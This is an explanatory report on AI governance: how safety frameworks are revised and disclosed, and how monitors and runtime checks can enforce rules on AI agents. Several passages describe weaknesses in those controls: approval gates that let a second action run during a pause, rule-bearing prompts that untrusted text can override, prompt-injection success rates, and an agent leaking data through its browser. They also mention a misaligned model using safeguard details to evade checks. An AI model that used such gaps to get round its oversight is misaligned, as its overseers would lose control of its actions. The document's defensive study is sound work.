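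| Text | Who receives the framework | Duty on mitigations | Limit on release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public | Follow the developer's own framework | Only if the framework sets one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first passed | The public and state authorities | Implement appropriate safeguards | No deployment at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
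| RAISE Act as amended | The public | Follow the developer's own framework | Only if the framework sets one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | The AI Office | Mitigate until risks meet the developer's criteria | Release depends on acceptable risk | Set by the AI Act |

### How developers change their frameworks

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act hold developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can stay compliant by replacing it with a weaker one. Under both laws, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The EU Code asks for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

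In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader would learn from such explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each changelog, announcement or marked-up copy, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it affected any of six features, such as a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or the strength of the obligation. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader would learn from the developer's account alone that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

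Four of the pairs, all from Elon Musk's company xAI, came with no account at all. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

| What a reader would learn from the developer's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

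On a strict reading, Zhu counts the last two rows as silent changes, which make up 64% of the total (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), or 49% if changes are grouped by section of the document. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version omits the number and refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

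Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 commitments, and the share falls to just under half when those are included, so the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Where they published an account of their changes, 70% of weakenings went unmentioned on the strict reading, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

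The exact percentages depend on judgement. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and language models did all the independent checks. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the developer had announced. On a sample of fifty commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under two of the models' coding, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The broad result holds, but the boundary between a full and a partial announcement is uncertain.

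The study compares documents and does not examine the safeguards. A developer could delete its promise about the filter but still run it, or switch the filter off without changing the promise. Zhu relates the pattern to **decoupling**, the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its practice, but draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions. Showing decoupling would require evidence of what the developers did.

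The duty to justify changes has not obviously made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% across the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% across the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions. In the one revision that Zhu traced in full, the markup showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it missed two on the strict reading.

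Anyone who has both versions can also compare them with ordinary software. The AI Office receives every update from developers that sign the Code, so it could do this routinely. The public may not have both versions. Zhu found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same web address or version label. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers could see the document's list of changes but not check it.

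### Withholding details about safeguards

More detail can make a disclosure less safe. Publishing the exact requests that a developer's biological weapons filter misses, for example, would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals that its developer did not intend, could also use such details to evade safeguards. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since describing their internal systems might help competitors.

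Cryptographers usually publish their algorithms, because a good cipher stays secure as long as the key is secret. A content filter has no equivalent of the key. Its most sensitive details are its mistakes, and the developer may be unable to correct all of them before someone exploits them.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The original RAISE Act would also have let the attorney general see a version with only the redactions that federal law requires. The AI Office's access under the EU Code is similar. Such access lets officials check details that the public cannot see, if their office has staff who understand them.

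A developer can still publish a good deal. Charnock and colleagues list information it could disclose about models it uses for its own research and engineering. The list includes the types of safeguard in place, how the developer stress-tested them, which uses it prohibits and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They suggest publishing summaries and giving more sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators. The developer could also give some information to regulators first and publish it after a short delay.

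The developer could report how many people attacked the biological weapons filter, for how long and in which languages, and how often they succeeded. It could withhold the prompts that worked. Some developers already publish such figures for prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' reports on models released up to July 2025 and found that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. This figure shows how weak the safeguards were without revealing how to defeat them.

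### Where information comes in the order of risk control

Product safety standards put information last among the ways to control a risk. ISO 12100, the general international standard for designing safe machinery, sets out three steps. The designer of a metal press first tries to remove the hazard, perhaps by making the gap too narrow for a hand. If that is not enough, the designer adds a protective measure, such as a guard that stops the press when someone opens it. Finally, the designer uses warnings and instructions to address the remaining risk, but may not substitute them for the earlier steps.

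ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same order. The maker of an infusion pump could first design a connector that does not fit the wrong tube, then add an alarm for a blocked line, and finally tell nurses what to check.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act applies this approach to high-risk AI systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they then add mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information to the organisations that use the system (deployers) and, where appropriate, train them. The draft European standard on AI risk management takes its ranking of controls from the same tradition.

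European regulators were once stricter and did not let manufacturers count the last step, giving information to users, as reducing risk any further. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 kept the international text but added this rule in annexes comparing the standard with the EU's medical device directives. The directives required manufacturers to tell users about residual risk, the risk left after all the controls, so under the annexes this information could not itself be one of the controls.

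That argument conflates disclosing a residual risk with giving instructions for preventing harm. A patient who is told that an implant fails in 2% of cases may be able to do nothing about that risk, while a nurse who is told to close a clamp before changing a tube can prevent an injury.

The current edition of ISO 14971, published in 2019, lists "information for safety", with training where appropriate, as the third option for controlling risk, and separately requires manufacturers to disclose significant residual risks. The EU's newer Medical Device Regulation includes the same third option, and the 2021 European amendment that links the standard to that regulation does not repeat the rule from 2012. Manufacturers can therefore count an instruction as a risk control, but they must verify that their controls work. For the clamp, they could watch nurses use the pump and record how many follow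 the instruction.

A published AI safety framework fits neither category well. It mainly describes the developer's own procedures, and a chatbot user can do little with that information. The transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model is closer to information for safety, because it states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, which a business customer can act on.

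### When a warning reduces risk

Whether disclosure counts as a mitigation depends partly on the definition. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* defines a mitigation as any action that makes a risk less likely or reduces its impact. The 831 proposed mitigations it collected from 13 documents include disclosure practices. This shows that many experts regard disclosure as a way to reduce risk, but the paper sorted the proposals without testing them. Disclosure is not a technical mitigation, because it adds no mechanism to the system.

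Disclosure can reduce risk, as the history of aspirin shows. In the early 1980s, US researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver of children recovering from viral infections. Health authorities warned parents and doctors, and warning labels followed. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay et al., 1999) reports that recorded cases fell from a peak of 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987. The study cannot rule out every other cause, but the sharp fall came after the reports about aspirin. The tablets had not become any safer for children, but parents could easily switch to a different medicine.

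A warning can also change behaviour in unintended ways. US regulators warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a proxy for suicide attempts, rose by about 22%. Critics dispute the proxy, and the study found no change in completed suicides. The study is still a reason to measure the harm itself as well as whether people heeded the warning.

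Warnings about AI can work like the aspirin warning if the person who receives them controls the decision and has a safer option. A company might learn that its transcription tool makes many mistakes with Scottish accents and send those recordings to a human typist. A warning does much less for people who have no say in how the system is used, such as job applicants marked down by a ranking tool. It also does nothing to stop deliberate misuse, since someone trying to make a biological weapon will ignore the developer's terms prohibiting it.

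## When a system can enforce a rule on its own

A technical safeguard such as the payment check can stop even someone who ignores a warning. Only some rules can be enforced this way, and computer scientists worked out much of the theory long before companies had AI agents to control.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had relied mainly on keeping outsiders away from its machines, which doesn't stop a legitimate user from writing a program to read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a **reference monitor** to counter this threat. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, with users and programs down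 the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for a monitor that people could rely on. It must check every access. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to be as trustworthy as the monitor. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, since a user who can edit the list of permissions can grant himself any permission. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works correctly.

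The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it did jobs such as input and output for the program. Even if the operating system is treated as the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on such tests when they found no flaw, because a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown.

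The payment check meets the first condition only if the agent has no other way to spend money. If a browser on the same computer has a saved company credit card, the agent may be able to buy a 40,000-euro machine without submitting an order to the payment system.

Current AI agents often fail to meet this condition. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five of them let a developer require a person's approval before an action. In all five, if the agent proposed two actions in the same step, the framework could pause one for approval and carry out the other during the pause. An operator who clicked "reject" might reasonably assume that nothing had happened, even if the other action had already sent an email. In 215 of 1,200 runs with live AI models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause. The fault did not appear on a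 benchmark of customer service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

Khan's repair is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone has decided on it. It blocked every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each action that changed data. The guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect goes through the gate, which engineers have to establish by counting the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, first claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from agent to system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and the paper withdrew the claim.

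A rule in the agent's prompt, such as an instruction never to pay more than 5,000 euros without approval, fails the condition on tampering. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, so the text can override it.

### Rules whose violations show in the history

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's conditions still cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a running program and stop it before a step that would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation can be detected from a finite sequence of events. Computer scientists call these rules **safety properties**, which forbid something from ever happening, whether or not it is dangerous.

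The proof starts from the fact that a monitor has only the history of a single run of the program, so the rule must judge each run without reference to any others. The monitor has no information about the future, so it cannot allow a forbidden step on the assumption that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop first. It also has to intervene at a definite point, so each violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. More formally, a rule is a safety property if, for every run that breaks it, there is some number of steps *i* after which no continuation could comply.

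Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which would prevent it from passing on the contents. If the rule covers only protected files, a machine with two states can enforce it:

| Current state | Program reads a protected file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protected file read | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
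| File read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Suppose an agent emails a greeting to a customer, opens the salary file, calculates an average and tries to email the result. The machine starts in the first state and allows the greeting. It switches state when the agent opens the file, then allows the calculation but blocks the second email. It only needs to track whether the agent has read a protected file and never has to interpret a message.

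This makes the monitor reliable but crude, since it would also have stopped an email about lunch. The company wants to prevent leaks of salary information, but Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals something about the file depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, which is not in the history. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that blocks some harmless messages as well as the leak.

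The machine also depends on a complete definition of "send". Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the designer has to identify them all. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) applies this to AI, explaining that the position of a check determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

Many useful rules for agents fit Schneider's theory. *VIGIL* (2026) uses it to enforce rules on sequences of tool calls, such as allowing an action only after a required check. The rule on large purchases has this form, because a payment that arrives before its approval breaks the rule and the payment system can detect this immediately.

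### Rules that something must happen

A standard might require the company with the ranking tool to eventually answer every complaint from a rejected applicant. No finite record can show that the company broke this rule, because it could still answer later. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

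A deadline makes a violation detectable. If the company must answer within 14 days and has not, it is clearly in violation on the fifteenth. The monitor still cannot prevent the violation, because the deadline passes even if the monitor stops the software. Schneider used a similar case, a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, to show that monitors cannot enforce even all safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

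Drafters can sometimes get around this by turning the duty into a restriction that software can enforce. For example, they could bar the ranking tool from processing new applications while any complaint has gone unanswered for more than 14 days. The company could still ignore the complaint, but it couldn't use the tool until it replied.

A mechanism that can delay an action can enforce more rules than one that can only allow or block it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that only allows or blocks cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall a payment it has allowed, and blocking every payment would also stop those that were about to be confirmed. A system that holds each payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it. *Kairos* (2026) holds AI agents' actions in a staging area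 in this way. It must notify the agent when it refuses an action, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had taken place. The method suits actions that can wait, such as paying an invoice, but not urgent ones, such as a fall detector's alarm.

### Rules that need several cases compared

When the ranking tool rejects an applicant who took parental leave, the log records a rejection that may have been justified. To find out whether the leave counted against her, someone has to compare the result with that of the same application without the leave. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call this kind of rule a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on a set of runs. One of their examples is a rule that the average response time over all runs must stay below one second, so whether a single slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

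*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in AI agents. In its main example, a scheduling assistant may tell other people when its user is free, but the reasons for busy periods must not affect which times it offers. Two weeks could have identical free slots, but if a busy slot in one of them is a confidential interview, the assistant might offer different times that week. Each offer is harmless by itself, and only comparing the two shows that the confidential information had an effect.

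Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations. Each run complies on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm. None of the six commercial and research guardrails they surveyed compares runs. They also tested nine language models as monitors. The models approved the assistant's steps almost every time when shown them one by one, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together.

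The company with the ranking tool has an easier task, because it can make the comparison before it sells the tool. It can submit the same application with and without the leave and see whether the rank changes. It can also delete career breaks from each application before the model processes it, although job dates may still reveal them. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider describe a similar approach in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), for a rule that a program must behave as if a secret file did not exist. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, but engineers can modify the program so that every list of files it requests leaves out the secret one.

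Software can enforce some kinds of fairness while a system runs, because counting a finite number of decisions is enough to reveal a violation. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a program that counts how many people from each group have applied and how many the system has accepted. It changes decisions where necessary so that the difference between groups stays within a limit after a fixed number of decisions.

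The method has drawbacks. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same technique, describes a system that accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in the first 1,000 decisions. A shield that took the past into account could allow a rate of 72% for group B in the next 1,000. If the groups stayed the same size, group B's overall rate would be 53.5%, close to group A's. But applicants in the second 1,000 would have different chances because of earlier decisions about other people. The technique in the thesis could guarantee the limit for one fixed period but not for a series of periods. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) offers a weaker assurance that does extend over time, with a high probability of fairness in the short term and a guarantee only in the long run.

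### McCann's argument from Rice's theorem

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues more broadly that judging a system's behaviour can never make what its rules cover match what it can do. These are the two boundaries of the title, and every system that acts in the world has both. If a system can do something that no rule covers, there is a risk. McCann calls a rule "theater" if it covers something the system cannot do, such as a filter that checks an agent's emails for credit card numbers when the agent has no access to card numbers.

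The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. It concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. "All the effects of this program comply with the policy" is such a property, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything. The theorem applies to programs in general-purpose languages such as Python, which AI agents can write and run. McCann concludes that any tool for judging whether such programs will comply must miss some violations, flag some harmless behaviour, or both.

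McCann's remedy is to separate computing from acting. The agent's code can run any calculation, but it cannot send an email or move money directly. It can only submit a structured request stating the action, the requester and the details. A single checked boundary receives every request and either performs the action or refuses. It decides by checking whether the request carries the right permission, which an algorithm can always determine. It does not have to predict what the program will do. McCann reports computer-checked proofs that, in a design of this kind, every effect a program can express passes through the boundary.

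McCann is right about judging a program before it runs, but the theorem does not rule out stopping it while it runs. Hamlen and colleagues made this distinction twenty years earlier. They considered a rule against writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can still enforce the rule by blocking the program when it is about to do so. The payment check works in the same way.

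The paper therefore goes too far when it states that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action breaks a policy. A monitor can determine this when the policy depends only on visible events, such as a limit on payments, though not in general when it depends on the future or on comparisons with other runs. Part of the disagreement is over words, since McCann uses "monitor" for something that only observes and "governance boundary" for something that can also block an action. On that definition, the remedy is a version of Anderson's reference monitor, built so that the agent's code cannot bypass it.

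Rice's theorem also does not explain the gaps Khan found, which arose because the frameworks left some actions unchecked. Engineers can find and close such gaps. McCann has a better argument that does not depend on the theorem. If a monitor covers 99% of the paths by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 actions takes an uncovered path is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 1,000 actions it is 99.996%.

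This calculation assumes that each action is independent and has a 1% chance of taking an uncovered path. An agent that pays 1,000 invoices through the same checked payment system may never take one, while an attacker looking for an uncovered path may find it on the first day. Not every unchecked action is harmful, either. Still, the figures show why nearly complete coverage is much less reassuring for an agent that acts thousands of times a day than for a person who acts ten times.

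Even if every action passes through one boundary, deciding what the boundary should refuse is harder. McCann describes an agent whose emails are filtered for sensitive data, but which sends data out through its web browser instead. A single boundary would receive the browser's request too, but a permission check would allow it if the agent has permission to browse. The boundary would need a further rule. It could forbid browsing after the agent has read sensitive records, as in Schneider's two-state machine, but that would block some legitimate work. Or it could check each request for sensitive data, which would sometimes produce errors.

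McCann, of Mashin, Inc., recommends the design of the same system that the paper measures, so its comparisons with rival approaches deserve some caution. For example, the paper claims that developers must rebuild an existing system to add this kind of control. Khan's gate is at least partial evidence against that claim, because it worked with all six existing frameworks, provided that engineers closed off the other routes.

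### Fixed checks and learned safeguards

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. It may not send anything after the user has withdrawn its access. It may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

Software can enforce the first two rules with **fixed checks**. One requires adding up the day's transfers, and the other storing whether the user has withdrawn access. With correct data and code, a fixed check always gives the right answer. The third rule, however, requires recognising personal data in ordinary writing. Developers usually use a **learned safeguard** for this, which is a model trained on examples to estimate how likely a message is to break the rule. The developer chooses how high the estimate must be for the system to block the message.

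A learned safeguard can miss a violation or block something harmless. For a given model, a stricter cut-off means fewer misses but more false blocks. Ray shows that any fixed set of information has a best possible trade-off, which no combination of models using the same information can beat. Better information may improve that trade-off. For example, a model that can look up whether a name belongs to a customer may do better than one that has only the email.

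Suppose the assistant tries to send 10,000 emails, of which 100 contain personal data that it should not send. A safeguard that misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless emails would let 5 bad emails out and block 198 harmless ones, about two thirds of all the emails it blocked. Staff reviewing the blocked emails might soon start approving them without reading them, or ask for a looser setting.

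Even well-measured error rates may not hold once a safeguard is switched on if nothing was blocked during the test. Ray points out that blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next. A learned safeguard also fails Anderson's condition that people should be able to analyse and test it completely, since nobody can do that with a large neural network. *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a model acting as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

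Developers still need learned safeguards, because many important rules depend on meaning. A list of forbidden words would not reliably catch a request for help with a biological weapon, in English or in Korean. It is sensible to use fixed checks wherever the rule allows and learned ones for the rest. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a safeguard for agents that write software, works this way. It first compares each operation with a fixed profile. If the profile does not cover the operation, a language model assesses whether it is safe and whether the task requires it.

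Fixed checks work particularly well for physical limits. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes such checks for laboratories in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. The designers set limits on temperature, pressure and robot position. If a command would take the equipment past a limit, a controller replaces it with the closest command that stays within the limits. This works whatever the AI system proposes, but it relies on accurate sensors and on equations that describe the equipment correctly.

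The difference between fixed checks and learned safeguards affects how a standard should be written, and it bears on Koch's test of which governance requirements suit runtime control. A clause can require a fixed check to stop every violation. It cannot reasonably require the same of a learned safeguard, so it has to state how many violations the safeguard may miss, how many harmless actions it may block, and on what test cases, much as functional safety standards set targets for failure rates.

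### Who chooses the rule

Suppose a recruitment firm programs its ranking tool to reject anyone with a career break of more than twelve months. The check covers every application, nobody can tamper with it, and engineers have verified the code. It would reject every parent who took more than a year of leave, and an auditor who tested it against its specification would find no fault. Human recruiters given the same instruction might have made some exceptions or complained.

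McCann acknowledges this limit. A system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and McCann leaves accountability and people's ability to contest decisions to other methods. Anderson's monitor likewise depends on the permissions it enforces, which come from "an external authority", and on the computer having identified each user correctly.

Besides picking a number, whoever chooses a rule has to translate a general aim into events that software can detect, as Schneider's warning about the many ways to send a message shows. Pandey and colleagues note that deciding which information an assistant's purpose entitles it to use can take substantial human judgement. If people get that decision wrong, the software will enforce the wrong rule as consistently as it would the right one.

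*Invisible Governance Is Not Enough*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, argues that automatic controls can hide these decisions. People affected by a limit may be unable to find out who set it, who approved it or how to challenge it. The post offers opinion without evidence, but a rejected applicant would have these questions. She needs to reach someone who can review her case and has the authority to change the rule for everyone else.

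Someone must also be responsible for exceptions. If a hospital's purchasing agent orders 6,000 euros' worth of ventilator parts at three in the morning, the payment check will block the order until a manager approves it, and every manager may be asleep. The hospital has to decide in advance who may override the check at night. The override must go through the payment system, which records who used it, or it becomes the kind of unchecked path Anderson warned about. Someone then has to review those records, because if the night staff override a limit every week, it is probably too low.

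## Turning a governance requirement into a working control

A policy usually needs rewriting before software can enforce it. "Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval" is clear enough for a manager, but a payment system can enforce it only if the rule also specifies which data field holds the price, whose approval counts and what happens to an unapproved order. Koch proposes a five-step method for this rewriting and applies it to a purchasing agent. His position paper does not test whether the method gives companies better controls.

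### Koch's five steps

The method starts with one objective from a standard or company policy, such as authorised and auditable access. Koch distinguishes the objective from the control that serves it and from the evidence that the control worked. For example, authorised access is an objective, a login that opens only certain systems is a control, and the record of refused logins is evidence.

Next, the company writes the proposed control as seven fields: who acts, what the action is, which resource or outside effect it touches, under what condition the rule applies, what the system decides, what evidence it leaves and who is accountable. The system can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, rewrite it or only log it.

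The third step is to score how well software could enforce the rule at runtime. A rule scores high if the harm must be stopped in advance, if the system can observe everything the rule depends on before the action, and if the rule is clear-cut and needs little social or ethical judgement. It also scores higher if mistakes are hard to undo and people can tell clearly from the log what happened. Koch drew partly on Schneider's work on which rules a monitor can enforce. Koch's rubric has no weights or pass mark, so two engineers could score the same rule differently.

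The company then assigns the rule to one or more layers. Design covers decisions made before the agent runs, such as which tools it gets. Runtime covers checks and approval gates. Assurance covers later review, including audits and incident reports. Koch adds a layer for the objective, which records the thresholds, the exceptions and who owns them. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

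Finally, the company names the evidence and the owner. Both are already among the seven fields, but Koch makes them a separate step because a rule without attributable logs or an owner is hard to audit.

### The purchasing agent

Koch's agent searches approved catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and asks for approvals. He sets five requirements for it:

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where Koch puts it |
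|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Design and runtime |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval | High | Runtime |
| The agent can access only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design and runtime |
| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design, audit and human review |
| Every action that changes data is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Runtime and later review |

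Koch writes out the seven fields for the rule on approved vendors. For the 5,000-euro rule he gives the layer and the evidence, and the other fields are easy to fill in. The same exercise fails for the ranking:

| Field | Approval above 5,000 euros | Fair, explainable and contestable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent, on behalf of a named employee | The purchasing agent |
| Action | Submit a purchase order | Rank the suppliers' quotes |
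| Resource | The company's money | Each supplier's chance of winning the order |
| Condition | The order total is above 5,000 euros | The ranking is unfair, by some definition |
| Decision | Escalate to an authorised manager, and allow the order only with a valid approval | Unclear |
| Evidence | Approval token, requester's identity, timestamp and a log that nobody can alter | Audit reports, explanations and a register of exceptions |
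| Owner | Head of procurement | Head of procurement |

The approval rule suits runtime enforcement because the payment system has the price and the approval before it pays, and money is hard to recover afterward. The manager still makes the hard judgment about whether the purchase is sensible.

Even this rule raises questions that the written policy left open. An order for 4,500 euros costs 5,400 once 20% VAT is added, so the company has to decide which figure counts. A subscription at 450 euros a month could count as a purchase of 450 euros or of 5,400 a year. If a manager approves an order for 6,000 euros and the agent then doubles the quantity, the approval should lapse, so the token has to record the amount. The engineer who implements the check will have to answer these questions if nobody in procurement does.

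Design decisions make runtime checks easier. Koch points out that a check for approved vendors is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. An agent that can also browse the web with a company card needs many more checks.

### Why fair ranking resists the same treatment

No data field records whether a ranking is fair. One manager may think it fair that the cheapest quote always wins, while another wants small suppliers to have a chance. Even if they agree on a definition, an unfair pattern may appear only across hundreds of rankings, after the company has placed the orders. Koch therefore relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

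He scores the three words together, though they are not equally hard to enforce. "Contestable" can be made almost as precise as the spending limit. The system could send every losing supplier the reasons and a contact address, and hold the order for ten days so that suppliers can object. "Explainable" can be partly enforced, because software can reject a ranking that has no explanation but cannot reliably tell whether the explanation is true. Only "fair" has no obvious check before the order goes out. Splitting the requirement first would let the payment system enforce more of it, leaving less for the auditors to judge.

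A control has what Koch calls policy fidelity if it keeps the meaning of the original objective. He warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic, and counts a badly placed runtime rule as a design failure even if it executes correctly. For example, the company might replace "fair" with something software can count, such as a rule that no supplier receives more than 40% of its orders. The software could enforce this limit every time, but a ranking that always put foreign suppliers last could still comply. The limit would also prevent a supplier from receiving half the orders even if it deserved them on merit.

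### How translation loses meaning

Researchers have measured this kind of loss on simpler rules about who may use which data. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used language models to help turn written rules into policies for the Policy Machine, access control software from NIST.

The software's policy language cannot express conditions. If students may register only until a deadline, the translation lets them register and keeps the deadline as a comment, which people can read but the software ignores. Habib and colleagues also tested a stricter version that leaves out every conditional permission. It is safer, but students could not register at all. The language also cannot express how strong a rule is. A rule that nurses *must* update a record would become permission to update it, so if no nurse ever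 did, the software would not flag it.

Other errors come from the translator. Suppose a policy lets a clerk see a patient's medical identifier, but the translated rule opens the whole record. The rule is correctly formed, so the software will run it without error messages even though it grants too much access. When the researchers planted such errors in the output of an earlier system, its five structural tests caught only 9.2% of them.

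Their remedy is to translate each rule back into English and have a language model check whether the original sentence states it. Across 714 sentences, the new system translated 95.7% faithfully and made errors in 31. The check flagged about 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. The other five mistranslated rules would have taken effect unless someone caught them another way. That is a good result for a translator, but in a hospital even one missed error could expose patient records.

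Checking each rule against its source cannot reveal requirements that were left out of the formal policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore requires a translation to have both coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement appears in the formal policy, and faithfulness means that the source justifies every rule. If a translation of Koch's five requirements omitted the limit to approved vendors, it could still be faithful, but the agent could buy from any vendor.

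The method checks coverage by splitting the policy into numbered requirements, so that a reviewer can see which ones have no rule. It checks faithfulness by giving the back-translator only the formal rule, so the model can't copy the original wording. It also tests the policy on recorded conversations, with a language model as judge. This test measures agreement with the judge's interpretation of the policy, so it would miss a misreading shared by the judge and the translation.

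Some documents have much less to translate into checks than others. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to extract rules from four documents and judge whether each rule allowed an objective pass-or-fail test:

| Document | Unique rules, after merging duplicates | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0 rules |
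| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, parts of Map and Measure | 117 | 44% | 7 rules |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 7 rules |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 86% | 31 rules |

A likely reason is that the privacy rule covers specific data and disclosures, while the AI Act often requires "appropriate" measures. "Testable" is also a weaker standard than Koch's, since a test may examine a log, a configuration file or a signed statement long after the event. The model identified 17 testable rules for the AI Act, none of which could be tested by examining the AI system's inputs and outputs.

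These shares are rough. The extraction found only about 55% of the passages that human annotators had marked in the AI Act, compared with 71% to 76% in the other documents. The passages it missed could be easier or harder to test than the ones it found.

### Governance-as-code for the AI Act

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to turn the same articles of the AI Act into automatic checks for generative AI. They wrote 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six groups, covering data, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risks and logs. Some checks run before a company releases a new version, some determine whether the release can go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. Each check produces a record that identifies the article it relates to.

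The criteria differ in how much they control. One checks that the underlying model's supplier has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, which shows only that a file exists. Another pauses irreversible actions until a person approves them, which is technical enforcement like the payment check.

The hardest part was to replace the Act's vague words with numbers. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy calculate the required pass rate on a set of attacks as

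required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop).

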